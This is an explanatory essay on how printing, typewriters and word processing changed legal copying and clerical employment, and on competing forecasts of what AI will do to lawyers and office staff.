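# What Printing, Typewriters and Word Processing Show About Forecasting AI's Effect on Legal and Clerical Work

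## How legal documents were made, from scribes to word processors

Lawyers produce documents for a living, including contracts, deeds, wills, and the written arguments they file in court. Scribes in Europe wrote nearly every text by hand until the mid-fifteenth century, and most legal documents were still handwritten until the late nineteenth. Three inventions did most to change this. The printing press spread through Europe from the 1450s, the Remington company began selling the first commercially successful typewriter in 1874, and IBM began the age of word processing in 1964 with a typewriter that could store text. People who forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to office work often reason from these older machines, because AI also makes documents cheaper. Most of the evidence is American, but for the age of printing it is mainly English.

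How well the comparison works depends on which part of the job each machine did. Composing is working out what a text should say, revising is changing an existing text, and reproducing is making more copies of it. A machine can greatly speed up one of these tasks while barely affecting the others.

### The law office before machines

In Melville's 1853 short story *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, a Wall Street lawyer draws up deeds and mortgages and employs scriveners, also called copyists, to write out the copies by hand. He has two scriveners and an errand boy of about twelve, and he hires a third scrivener, Bartleby, when business picks up. The lawyer keeps the drafting for himself. When one of his copyists tries to draft documents, he calls it an "unwarrantable usurpation of strictly professional affairs".

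Real offices worked in much the same way. *Woman's Place*, Davies's history of American office work, describes how a copyist took the lawyer's rough draft, wrote it out neatly with a quill pen and dried the ink with sand. Several people needed their own copy of a document. For a sale of land, Davies estimates that a lawyer would want at least four copies, one each for the seller, the buyer, the public records office and his own files.

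Every copy also needed checking, since a slip of the pen in a deed could change who owned what. One scrivener read the copy aloud while another followed in the original. For a long piece of court testimony in four copies, Melville's lawyer plans to read out the original while each of four clerks follows in one copy. A single reading then checks all four, but it occupies five people. (This checking is what Bartleby, in the line that made the story famous, "would prefer not to" do.)

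Melville gives the usual price of copying as four cents per hundred words. At that rate, a 3,000-word deed cost $1.20 to copy, and each additional copy cost the same. Offices did without copies where they could. According to Financial History (2020), lawyers in late nineteenth-century New York firms passed around original letters with an earnest request to return them soon.

Historians disagree about how good a job copying was. Michael Hoeflich, a legal historian, holds that scriveners were respected and well paid, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor's article traces technological changes to the law office*. Davies thinks that copying carried little responsibility and taught a clerk little about the rest of the business. Melville's lawyer remarks on the small income of his oldest scrivener, though fiction is weak evidence. Fast, accurate copyists may have earned good money in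 some offices without moving on to better jobs.

### What each machine did to a page of text

A printer using metal type sets a page letter by letter, inks it and presses sheets of paper against it. Setting the page takes longer than writing it out once, but each sheet then takes seconds to print, and all the sheets are identical. Printing suits texts that many people need in the same words, such as statutes and collected court decisions. It does not suit a house deed that only four people need, so scriveners kept working for four centuries after printing replaced the copying of books by hand.

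Printing did save some composing, through blank forms. The Illinois Central Railroad, for example, printed its notices of new station agents in bulk, with gaps for clerks to fill in the station, the date and the names, according to the Office Museum's *Antique Copying Machines*. Printed deeds and bonds with blanks likewise let lawyers reuse wording that had been composed once.

The copy press, which James Watt patented in 1780, made a copy or two of a single letter by pressing the freshly inked page against damp tissue paper.

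The typewriter replaced the pen stroke with a key that strikes a whole letter onto the paper. According to Hoke's *The Woman and the Typewriter*, the first Remington typed only capitals and hid the line from the typist. An 1878 model added lowercase letters. Typing was faster than writing with a pen, but much of the machine's value to a law office came from carbon paper, a thin pigment-coated sheet placed between two sheets of writing paper so that each keystroke on the upper sheet also marked the lower one.

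Carbon paper was older than the typewriter. Ralph Wedgwood patented a crude version in 1806, but it was messy, it copied badly under an ordinary pen, and courts did not admit carbon copies as evidence. A typewriter key, though, hits hard enough to mark several sheets. The Office Museum gives ten carbon copies as the practical limit; Hoke found a claim of thirty but thought the usual number was far lower. Even ten would have covered the four copies of a land sale. Carbon copies also needed much less checking, because the same keystrokes had made all of them. Offices that wanted hundreds of copies could use the mimeograph of the 1880s, which forced ink through a typed or handwritten stencil.

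The typewriter helped much less with composing. Its makers called it "the literary piano" and, Hoke writes, imagined novelists and poets creating at the keyboard, but businesses bought it instead, mostly to turn drafts and dictation into clean copy. According to a history published by the New York Courts, few of the editors who prepared the state's official reports of court decisions could type, and they preferred to write in longhand and leave the typing to secretaries.

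The typewriter did not help much with revising. If a lawyer added a sentence to page three of a typed contract, the typist had to retype that page and often the ones after it, and somebody had to check them again for new mistakes. The photocopier, which spread through offices in the 1960s, could reproduce a finished page in seconds but could not change the text.

Word processing stored the text separately from the paper, so a typist could revise a page without retyping it all by hand. IBM's Magnetic Tape Selectric Typewriter, introduced in 1964, recorded each keystroke on tape. To correct a mistake, the typist backspaced and typed over it, and the machine then typed out a clean page automatically at about 150 words a minute.

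Sellers of these early machines claimed that a typist could work at rough-draft speed without fear of errors, then retype and recheck only the changes. EDP Analyzer's *Word Processing* (1977), a report for managers of computer departments, concluded that neither benefit had really arrived. Typists had to enter editing codes along with the words, which slowed them down. The machines could handle typing errors and one-word changes, but a longer insertion could require retyping whole stretches of text.

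Machines with screens, on sale from late 1972, came much closer to the promise. A typist could insert, delete or move a paragraph, see the result at once, and print one document while she edited another. Some offices did similar editing without screens. At the oil company Union Oil, where most terminals lacked them, operators stored an 800-page computing manual and other texts on a computer some thirty miles away. To cut a passage, an operator typed the numbers of its first and last lines and a command to delete. Within a couple of years, revising stored manuals made up 70 percent of the operators' work.

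The meaning of "word processing" has changed over time. IBM took the term from the German *Textverarbeitung*, and at first it meant a way of organising an office, with specialist typists and their machines in one central room. Later it came to mean the machine, and then a program on a personal computer.

Word processors also help a little with composing. A lawyer can copy long passages from one document into another, as Andrew Godwin points out in *Typewriters and the law* in the China Business Law Journal, and many 1970s systems already kept a library of standard paragraphs. Reused text works like a printed form, except that the lawyer can change every word. It saves composing only when someone has already written something suitable. Working out what a new clause should say took as much thought on a screen as on paper.

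### How much faster the machines were

Histories of the office disagree about how much faster typing was than writing by hand. Hoeflich puts a good scrivener at about 30 words a minute and a good typist at 100, more than three times as fast. Hoke gives about 65 for the best writer by hand and 90 to 100 for the best typist, a gain of about half.

| Who and how | Words a minute | Source |
|---|---|---|
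| Good scrivener, by pen | 30 | University of Kansas |
| Fastest writers by hand | 65 | Hoke |
| Good typist | 100 | University of Kansas |
| Fastest typists | 90 to 100 | Hoke |
| Typist on a rough draft, 1970s | 55 to 65 | EDP Analyzer |
| Stored text, typed out by machine | 150 | EDP Analyzer |

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different people. Hoke's numbers describe the fastest writers and typists, and he adds that the averages were well below them. Hoeflich's scrivener is an ordinary good worker, but his "good typist" is as fast as Hoke's champions, which looks too high for a normal day in an office. A fairer comparison for the 30-word scrivener is the working typist of the 1970s, who typed 55 to 65 words a minute. By that comparison, the typewriter was about twice as fast as the pen for a single copy. Typists in the 1890s may have been slower, since they did not have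 electric machines. A writer whom Hoke quotes claimed in 1888 that the typewriter saved forty minutes in every hour, which would make it three times as fast as the pen. That is probably near the top of the plausible range.

For legal work, the typewriter's ability to make several copies at once mattered more than its speed. A scrivener writing 30 words a minute needed 100 minutes to copy the 3,000-word deed, so four copies took nearly seven hours. A typist working at 60 words a minute, with three carbons in the machine, finished all four in 50 minutes. This was eight times as fast, with a factor of two from typing speed and a factor of four from carbon paper.

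Composing shows no gain of this kind. In an experiment summarised in Gould and Boies (1978), *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking*, adults with a few hours' practice at dictation composed one-page letters about as fast as they did by hand, and outside judges rated the letters about as good. *EDP Analyzer* reported one consulting firm's estimate that people get their thoughts down at 15 words a minute in longhand and 60 in speech, so that dictating a letter ought to take a quarter of the time. The likeliest explanation for the lack of gain is that people spend most of their time deciding what to say, and talking faster does not shorten that. One-page letters are very different from contracts, though if anything a contract takes more deciding.

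### Tasks, occupations and two ways of counting workers

Each of these gains is in a single task, such as typing a brief (a written argument for a court). An occupation, such as legal secretary, is made up of many tasks. How much a machine affects an occupation depends partly on how much of the working day goes to the task it improves.

Scriveners spent nearly all day copying, and typists had largely replaced them by the early twentieth century. Other clerks of the scriveners' time had much more varied jobs. Davies describes young men in merchants' and brokers' offices who copied letters, kept the books, carried messages and went to the bank. The private secretary of the 1970s was more like these clerks than like a scrivener. By one estimate in *EDP Analyzer*, she spent only a fifth of her time typing. A machine that doubled her typing speed would free a tenth of her week, compared with half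 the week for someone who only typed.

Claims about what machines did to an occupation also depend on whether one uses its employment count, which is the number of people in it, or its employment share, which is that number as a percentage of all workers. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, of whom 50,000 are legal secretaries, a share of 0.5 percent. Twenty years later it has 16 million workers and 64,000 legal secretaries. The count has risen by 28 percent while the share has fallen to 0.4 percent, so the occupation could be described as either growing or declining.

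## Four views of what this history implies for AI

The same employment figures can support opposite forecasts. Typists and secretaries grew from under 0.5 percent of American workers in 1900 to 3 percent in 1950, and all office and administrative support jobs together reached 12.7 percent in 1980. Dorna Moini, who runs the legal software company Gavel, cited both figures in February 2026 to argue that machines create work by making documents cheaper. The economist David Deming also cites them in *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Forked Lightning. But he adds that the office and administrative support share had fallen to 6.8 percent by 2022, and he expects AI to eliminate the remaining jobs in time.

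Forecasters who reason from this history hold four main views. On the expansion view, cheaper documents bring in enough new work to keep or raise employment. On the displacement view, a machine that does an occupation's main task eventually removes the occupation. On the institutions view, laws, courts and professional rules determine the amount of legal work more than tools do. On the new-kind view, AI differs so much from earlier document machines that their record is a poor guide. Some of these views could be true together, because their holders often have different jobs in mind. For example, Deming writes mainly about secretaries and clerks, and Moini mainly about lawyers.

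### The expansion view

Moini argues that people expected one technology after another to shrink legal work, but that each one increased it. She counts six in her title. Five are tools for legal work: the typewriter, the word processor, computerised legal research, software that searches documents for lawsuits, and software that fills in standard contracts. The sixth seems to be the cash machine. While the legal tools spread, the number of American lawyers grew about twelvefold.

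Moini's explanation is that cheaper legal work lets more clients afford it and makes more problems worth a lawyer's time, while the harder questions still need human judgement. Her argument depends mostly on the people who now go without a lawyer. She says that roughly 80 percent of Americans cannot afford one, so a large fall in price could bring in millions who have never hired one.

She accepts that AI will replace some of what junior lawyers and paralegals do, but she expects new jobs to appear, such as lawyers who check AI-written work before it reaches a client or a court, and specialists who use AI to serve people who can't afford legal help today. She leaves open whether the unmet need for legal help is big enough to make up for the work AI takes over. Her company sells software that drafts and reviews contracts, which gives her a commercial reason to reassure lawyers about such tools.

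In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen offers a theory of when automation adds jobs and when it cuts them. He uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries, where manufacturing jobs grew alongside productivity for a century or more before further productivity gains began to cut them. He attributes the turn to demand. A family with one change of clothes buys a lot more cloth when the price drops, but a family with full wardrobes does not. On this theory, the expansion view is right about lawyers if demand for legal help is still far from satisfied.

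### How the price of legal work affects employment

Bessen's idea can be written as a short formula based on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose that a town buys 1,000 contracts a year and each takes 10 hours of work, which makes 10,000 hours in all. A new tool cuts the labour needed per contract to a fraction u of what it was. If prices fall in step with labour, the price of a contract also drops to the fraction u. With an elasticity of e, the town then buys u^(−e) times as many contracts as before. Total work is the number of contracts times the hours in each, so employment changes by the factor

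u^(−e) × u = u^(1−e)

If the tool saves 15 percent of the labour, u is 0.85 and a contract takes 8.5 hours. If e is 0.5, the town buys about 1,085 contracts, which take 9,220 hours, and employment falls by 8 percent. If e is 1.5, it buys about 1,276 contracts, which take 10,850 hours, and employment rises by 8 percent. If e is exactly 1, the extra contracts use up all the time saved.

| Elasticity (e) | Volume of work, u = 0.85 | Employment, u = 0.85 | Volume of work, u = 0.10 | Employment, u = 0.10 |
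|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 32 | 3.2 |

The right-hand columns show a tool that does 90 percent of the work. The result in the bottom row, where a labour-saving tool creates jobs, is a form of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg 2026), the version for lawyers is that if AI makes a lawyer ten times more productive, legal services get cheaper, more people use them, and the country needs more lawyers. In the table, an elasticity of 1.5 would require clients to buy 32 times as much legal work as they do now.

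The formula also depends on several assumptions that may not hold in law:

- **Prices fall as much as labour does.** This requires labour to be nearly the whole cost and competition to pass the savings on to clients. If the price of a contract fell by only 7.5 percent in the example above, then even at an elasticity of 1.5 the town would buy only 1,124 contracts, and employment would fall by more than 4 percent.
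- **The elasticity stays the same however far prices fall.** Bessen found that in manufacturing it did not.
- **Nothing else changes demand.** Population growth, rising incomes and new laws can all raise the amount of legal work people want at any given price. Economists call this a demand shift. If lawyers multiplied after a new tool arrived, a demand shift may be the reason.
- **The same occupation does the remaining work.** Firms may give it to somebody else. The World Economic Forum (2016) published an account of Bessen's argument in which telephone operators dwindled while receptionists multiplied.

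The bank teller, the example that expansionists cite most, shows why demand shifts matter. In the World Economic Forum account, cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more and ended up with more tellers. Moini reports that the average branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while banks opened 43 percent more urban branches. Together, these changes imply 7 percent fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Yet she also reports that the number of tellers doubled between 1970 and 2010. If her figures are right, most of that growth must have come from something other than cheaper branches, probably including a larger and richer population. Lichtenberg uses the same example as a warning, since teller employment eventually fell sharply.

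### The displacement view

Deming agrees that the typewriter created jobs, and explains that typewriters "can't write by themselves". Every page needed a typist, so when businesses wanted more pages they hired more typists. The personal computer weakened that link by letting authors change, file and copy digital documents without a typist. Secretaries then spent more of their time on scheduling and meetings, until shared electronic calendars took over some of that work too.

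Deming argues that office support jobs exist to make it cheaper to store and pass on information, and that they multiplied when information was scarce. Information is now abundant, and he expects AI to push the cost of routine information processing close to zero. He thinks jobs such as administrative assistant and financial clerk will disappear as a result, though it may take half a century. Legal secretaries' typing, filing and scheduling are the kind of work he means, though he does not single them out.

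He compares this to farming. For most of history, a shortage of physical power limited how much food people could grow. Steam and electricity removed the limit, and most farm work disappeared because people only need so much food. In the formula, this means the elasticity of demand for food is low. If it were 0.2, and machines cut the labour per unit of food to a tenth, farm employment would fall to about 16 percent of its old level.

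Scriveners are an older example from the law. Randy Gordon, a Texas lawyer, remarks in *Technology and the Lawyer's Lot* (2018) that the typewriter made Bartleby's job obsolete long ago. He distinguishes tools that save labour from tools that displace workers. A chair lift saves skiers a climb without putting anyone out of work. The typewriter displaced scriveners, even though it created jobs for far more typists than there had ever been scriveners. The expansion view and the displacement view can therefore both be right about the typewriter, depending on whether one looks at the occupation or the whole office.

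An occupation can also disappear without lasting harm to most workers. Between 1910 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T replaced many of its operators, most of them young women, with mechanical switches. Deming reports that the next cohorts did no worse, because they found other work, especially as typists and secretaries. The displacement view therefore implies that legal secretaries should not expect their occupation to last another two generations, but it does not imply mass unemployment.

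Deming is much less sure about jobs that analyse information, which would include most lawyers' jobs. These grew after 1980 as clerical jobs shrank, and he thinks both changes had the same cause, since people with more information than they can handle will pay somebody to make sense of it. He gives two reasons why AI may not replace these workers. First, AI models do best on tasks with many past examples, while people are good at guessing from very little, so a person who uses a model and knows when to overrule it may do better than either a person or a model alone. Second, many decisions depend on what a rival will do. His example is two competing firms choosing where to open stores. If both consult the same model, the one with the better person in charge should win. A lawsuit, with a lawyer on each side, looks like another good example.

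A study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, which Gordon summarises, gives a more practical reason for treating lawyers and their staff differently. Lawyers spent very little of their time reviewing documents, the task software had automated most, and much more on strategy, writing, advising clients, appearing in court and investigating facts. But Gordon was writing about the software of 2018, which could help with legal writing and research but not do them. Today's AI models draft contracts and summarise case law, so less of a lawyer's day is now protected from automation.

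### The institutions view

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) is by Curl, then a law student at Harvard, and Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. They distinguish the inputs to legal work, such as hours and software, from its outputs, such as contracts, motions and briefs. Clients want outcomes, such as a settled dispute or a completed deal, and AI can make outputs much cheaper without making outcomes any cheaper. The paper names three bottlenecks that keep AI from making outcomes cheaper.

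**Professional regulation.** American states forbid non-lawyers to practise law, which includes applying legal knowledge to a particular person's case. The rules are vague about software, and a company that breaks them risks fines and even criminal charges. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal forms, has faced repeated lawsuits over these rules since 2011, in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey.

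The rules can stop even basic help. More than 70 percent of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York has a form that lets them respond by ticking boxes, but one box is for "laches" (a defence that the other side waited too long). The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from the state's rules. The court did, but an appeals court overturned its order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. An AI model could explain the form to anybody with a phone, but whoever offered it would face the same legal doubt.

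Most states also limit who may share in legal fees, which in practice means that lawyers own the law firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that this keeps small firms inefficient. She cites a 2017 survey in which lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. They spent much of the rest finding clients and chasing bills. A large company could centralise that work, but the rules deter such companies from forming. Arizona abolished its limits, and the number of firms licensed under the new rules rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar trial but then raised its entry requirements, and the number of firms in the trial fell from 39 to 11. Firms in both states could buy the same AI tools, so the rules probably explain most of the difference.

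**Adversarial dynamics.** Winning a lawsuit often depends on whether your lawyers do better work than the other side's. Suppose two opposing companies each file two motions at $10,000 apiece, and AI then cuts the price to $2,000. If either company keeps filing two while the other files ten, it may lose, so both file ten. Each still pays $20,000, and neither is more likely to win. Curl and colleagues think something similar happened when documents went digital, because lawyers used the growing mass of files to raise their opponents' costs even though searching became easier. Firms that bill by the hour have little reason to limit this extra work.

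The arms race is bad for clients but fairly good for lawyers' jobs. In the example, the price fell to a fifth and the number of motions rose fivefold, so the elasticity of demand was 1 and the lawyers worked as many hours as before. A historian who looked only at the number of lawyers could mistake this for the expansion view, in which new clients get help they could not afford before. The effect is weaker in contract negotiations, where both sides can gain, and Curl and colleagues say it does not apply to work like estate planning, where there is no opponent.

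**Human involvement.** Even if AI gets so cheap that neither rules nor arms races can absorb the savings, judges will still have to decide cases, and the people who sign contracts will still need to understand them. An AI model might draft fifty excellent clauses in a moment, but a company's lawyer needs time to work out what they would mean for the company. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel estimates, very roughly, that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would add at most 30 percent to their capacity. Some state courts already handle large numbers of debt cases by passing them to assistants.

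Curl and colleagues acknowledge that this bottleneck depends partly on a value judgement. Courts could let AI decide more cases, and many people already accept privacy policies without reading them. Curl and colleagues respond that people accept these policies because they have no power to negotiate, so this is weak evidence that they would be happy to sign contracts they do not understand.

Curl and colleagues forecast that AI will make legal work more abundant, but that legal outcomes will stay expensive unless states and courts change their rules. They do not forecast how many lawyers there will be. If they are right, though, jobs will depend heavily on regulators' choices, because strict rules would protect lawyers' work for some time, while looser rules would let companies and nonprofits take a good deal of it. They expect in-house lawyers to draft less and advise more on business decisions.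 They also worry that AI will take the entry-level tasks through which junior lawyers learn the job.

### The new-kind view

Richard Susskind has spent his career on computers and the law. In the 1980s he helped build what he thinks was the first commercial AI system for lawyers, a decision tree with more than two million paths. In June 2025, in the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he called the first 65 years of legal technology "a story of automation", meaning that lawyers kept their old procedures and used machines to speed them up. He expects AI to also bring what he calls innovation and elimination.

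He uses surgery to explain innovation. A robot that does part of an operation is automation, while a treatment that cures the patient without an operation is innovation. In law, a tool that drafts a lawyer's brief faster is automation. A system that lets people settle a dispute themselves, without lawyers or a court, would be innovation. Elimination means a system detects the problem early enough that no dispute arises. If he is right, the number of typing or legal jobs each earlier machine created is evidence only about automation.

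Susskind expects AI to make lawyers more productive at first and later to let non-lawyers do their own legal work, with the big change coming in the 2030s. He opened a March 2025 article in *The Times*, quoted in Law Gazette, with a stronger forecast: if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress, "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035". That date depends on the AI companies' forecasts, so it should not count as independent support for them. He has since made a stronger claim about what AI will be able to do. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports his argument that lawyers are wrong to think the need for human judgement will stop AI from taking on most of their role.

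Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of why the past may mislead. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), begins with the history of farming. Machines first made farmers better at parts of the job. Then machines took over some parts completely, and farmers produced more by concentrating on the rest. Even with 90 percent of the job automated, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. (This is the middle row of the table, where the elasticity is 1.) Eventually machines did almost everything, and people left for factories and later for offices. Amodei thinks AI might follow this path but would "bet pretty strongly against it", for four reasons:

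- **Speed.** In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers. Workers and employers adjust much more slowly than that.
- **Breadth.** Entry-level jobs in law, finance and consulting need similar general abilities. Someone who lost a job in one of these fields could once move to another, but AI may disrupt all three together. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei calls it "a general labor substitute for humans".
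- **Ability.** AI seems to be climbing from the work of weaker performers towards that of stronger ones. Retraining helps people whose particular skill is out of date, but it may not help people whom AI outperforms at most kinds of thinking.
- **Gaps.** Earlier machines left something for people to do, such as loading the raw material. Even if that was only 1 percent of the old job, workers could make a hundred times as many goods. AI companies look for what their models do badly and train the next model to do it.

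The point about gaps applies most directly to the expansion view. The formula treats u as a fixed fraction, so each contract always needs some human work, and enough extra contracts can make up for the loss. If each new model lowers u again, the number of contracts has to keep growing just to hold employment level, and demand that was elastic at first may stop growing fast enough.

Amodei has also partly accepted the expansion view. Lichtenberg reports that at a press event in May 2026, he invoked the Jevons paradox and said that the last 10 percent of a job can expand until it fills people's time. He also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg suggests that he may have changed his mind because of the evidence, or may have found the gloomier forecast politically damaging. By November he was again warning that AI could replace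 some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026).

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, is more confident. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him. Eight months earlier, Susskind had objected to claims that the legal profession had 18 months left. He argued that people who say this confuse the technology's advance with its adoption, which is slower and less predictable. Suleyman and Amodei both run businesses that sell AI, so they benefit when customers expect a lot from it, but they also know more than most people about what is coming.

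### Where the four views part

Which view is right depends a good deal on who does the work that a machine leaves over. The expansion view holds only if some of that work stays with lawyers and their staff, even if each document takes far less of their time. Deming thinks the remaining work in clerical jobs will shrink to almost nothing, and Amodei thinks this could happen in most desk jobs. The history can show where copying, typing and drafting went after each earlier machine, and whether the people who lost those tasks kept their jobs.

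The views also depend on different assumptions about demand. Moini's view depends on clients buying much more legal help when it gets cheaper. The growth in the number of lawyers would support her view if falling prices caused it, but much less so if it happened because the country grew richer and passed more laws. Curl and colleagues also raise the possibility that clients bought more legal work and got little benefit from it. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how the number and length of documents changed, as well as the number of lawyers.

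Forecasts of the timing range from Suleyman's 18 months to Deming's half century. Amodei accepts that many businesses will take years to adopt AI, but he expects start-ups either to help slower companies adopt it or to replace them. The typewriter and the word processor give some idea of how long offices used to take to adopt new technology.

Forecasters also disagree about how much past mistakes should count. Law Gazette points out that Susskind was already suggesting in 2008 that machines would take over from lawyers, and that there are now more lawyers than ever. Moini sees such failed predictions as a reason to expect the next one to fail. Amodei could reply that they failed because earlier machines handled only a narrow part of what lawyers do, and that this limit no longer applies. Whether he would be right depends on how much of the composing AI can do, since printing presses, typewriters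 and word processors left almost all of it to people.

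## Who did the copying and typing after each change

Printers took over the copying of books, but scribes still copied documents that only a few people needed. In England this work became the trade of law-writing. Law-writers learned to make neat copies as apprentices, and most then worked for law-stationers or found customers by putting up notices at the courts. According to Wikipedia's *Law-writer*, the trade lasted into the early twentieth century.

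Printers did take over one kind of legal copying, the kind done from a model. English lawyers, and later American ones, have used form books (collections of sample documents) since the twelfth century, according to Boston College Law Library's *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*. Much of the wording of a routine lease or summons was therefore already written long before printing, and a clerk only had to find the right sample and copy it with the new names and dates. Printers first made form books cheaper, and later sold the samples themselves on loose sheets with blanks for the details.

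### Printed forms in Kansas

Hoeflich's *Legal Forms and the Practice of Law in Nineteenth-Century Kansas* (2016) draws on three printed pages that he found pasted into an old law book. They list the blank forms that George W. Crane & Co., a Topeka publisher, sold in about 1890. For civil cases in the justice courts, the lowest in the state, a lawyer could buy five kinds of affidavit (a sworn written statement), seven forms for seizing a debtor's property and eleven for collecting a debt from somebody who owed the debtor money. There were 22 more for criminal cases. For the district courts, one level up, Crane sold ten forms for foreclosures alone.

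Crane charged by the size of the paper, and the largest forms cost three cents each. At the four cents per hundred words that Melville's lawyer mentions, a scrivener would have charged 20 cents to copy out a 500-word form, although Melville was writing about New York some forty years earlier. The law book already contained many of the same forms, so a lawyer who owned it could have copied them out for free. Hoeflich thinks lawyers bought the blanks because copying took time and a clerk would have been expensive for a country lawyer. One country lawyer in the East had his children do the copying. With a blank, the printer did most of the scrivener's work and the lawyer filled in the gaps himself.

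Lawyers probably passed little of the saving on to clients. Lawyers in Kansas mostly charged the minimum in a published list of fees. In one county the minimum was $25 for an appearance in the justice courts and $100 in the district court. The fee did not depend on how long the papers took, so a lawyer who spent three cents on a form instead of an hour on copying kept the saving. Cheaper documents could not attract more clients because the lawyer's fee stayed the same.

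Some of the forms went to people who were not lawyers. A township trustee could pay $3 for a record book with instructions and printed pages for roads, township property and poor relief. A tax assessor could buy a printed complaint to use against a taxpayer who refused to list his belongings. These officials could now produce adequate legal paperwork without legal training. It is unclear how much work this took from lawyers and scriveners, because Hoeflich had a price list but no sales records.

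### The copyist's job splits in two

*Woman's Place is at the Typewriter* (Davies, 1982) describes how offices that bought typewriters divided the copyist's job between a stenographer, who took dictation in shorthand and wrote up the notes, and a typist, who made further copies. In one example, a manufacturer with thirty customers who have not paid dictates a single letter to a stenographer, who writes it out and passes it to two or three typists with a list of names. He saves money because the stenographer does only the part that needs shorthand.

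In practice, most women who worked as stenographers or typists did both jobs, according to research cited in the Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*. Stenographers often added their own shortcuts to the standard shorthand, so sometimes nobody else could read their notes. A lawyer who dictated no longer wrote out the first draft, and the stenographer took over that work as well as the copyist's.

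New York's older law firms resisted hiring stenographers for some time because they thought them intrusive. Around 1900, according to Financial History, the firms had too much work for the old methods and began to hire women as stenographers, typists and secretaries in place of male copyists. By 1920 legal services employed more typists than any other American industry except business services, insurance and the railways, and most of the women in legal services were typists.

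Employers also saved a great deal by paying women less than men, and Hoeflich told the University of Kansas that this was why almost all typists were women. In Philadelphia in 1890, men in offices earned an average of $926 a year and women $433, according to the Early Office Museum. If a typist worked twice as fast as a scrivener for half the pay, the labour cost of a page fell by three quarters, and the lower pay contributed as much to the saving as the machine did.

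Employers could have made the second saving without the machine, and some did. In the 1860s a guide to women's jobs advised its readers to rent an office together and sell copying by pen at three to four cents per hundred words, and Davies notes that some women copied for lawyers. In 1869 the US Patent Office brought 53 women copyists into its building at $700 a year. It found their work as good as that of male clerks on $900, and it cut the number of men. (Not all of this copying was useful. In 1866 the head of a new Treasury bureau found women copying out letters by pen that a copy press had already copied, and he put them to work on import statistics instead.)

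Davies thinks offices turned to women when they did because employers ran short of educated men. The pay gap does not explain the timing, since women's labour had always been cheaper than men's. Growing companies needed managers as well as clerks, and a man who could spell and do arithmetic could usually hope for something better than typing. The number of lawyers, for example, nearly tripled between 1870 and 1900. Meanwhile, more girls than boys were finishing high school, and typing was too new to be seen as men's work.

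The job paid women well compared with the alternatives. Hoke reports that typists and stenographers in north-eastern cities earned $6 to $15 a week at the end of the century, while factory workers earned $1.50 to $8 and servants $2 to $5. But the job rarely led to better ones. Davies found that people who started as typists often stayed typists for years, partly because employers thought that skill at the machine made someone less useful for other office work. Some copyists had been stuck in the same way, but the new job title made it easier to keep people in the role.

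### Counting the typists

The U.S. Census Bureau's historical series puts stenographers, typists and secretaries in one group. The group's share of employment in each census is its count divided by the number of workers in that census.

| Year | Stenographers, typists and secretaries | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 134,000 | 0.5% |
| 1910 | 387,000 | 1.0% |
| 1920 | 786,000 | 1.9% |
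| 1930 | 1,097,000 | 2.3% |
| 1940 | 1,223,000 | 2.4% |
| 1950 | about 1,650,000 | 2.8% |
| 1960 | 2,313,000 | 3.4% |
| 1970 | 3,914,000 | 4.9% |

These figures agree well with Deming's for 1900 and 1950. The group kept growing long after 1950, and by 1970, after a decade of photocopying, nearly one American worker in twenty was a stenographer, typist or secretary.

Hoke's totals are much higher, at 200,000 women stenographers in 1900 and 2,000,000 in 1930. These cannot be right, since the census found only 134,000 people of both sexes in the whole group in 1900 and 1.1 million in 1930. The table reproduced by the Early Office Museum has 86,000 women stenographers and typists in 1900 and 775,000 in 1930. A second table on the same page covers women in all kinds of clerical work, including bookkeepers and general clerks, and has 214,000 and 1,964,000 for the same years. Hoke's numbers look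 like these totals rounded, so he or his source probably mixed up the two groups. The mistake more than doubles the number of women typists but hardly changes their growth over the period, which was about ninefold on the correct figures and tenfold on his.

Historians also disagree about what share of stenographers and typists were women in 1880. Davies reports 40 percent. *Keys to Upward Mobility* (Rashid 2025), a working paper by an economist at Northwestern University, finds 12 percent, or 232 of 1,866 people. According to ABC-CLIO's *Occupations for Women* (2020), the published tables of the 1880 census grouped stenographers and typists with clerks, bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants. Davies's figure seems to come from a rough estimate of 2,000 women in a group of 5,000, while Rashid sorted the original census returns into modern categories. Neither figure is very reliable. For 1900,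 the two sources nearly agree, at about three-quarters.

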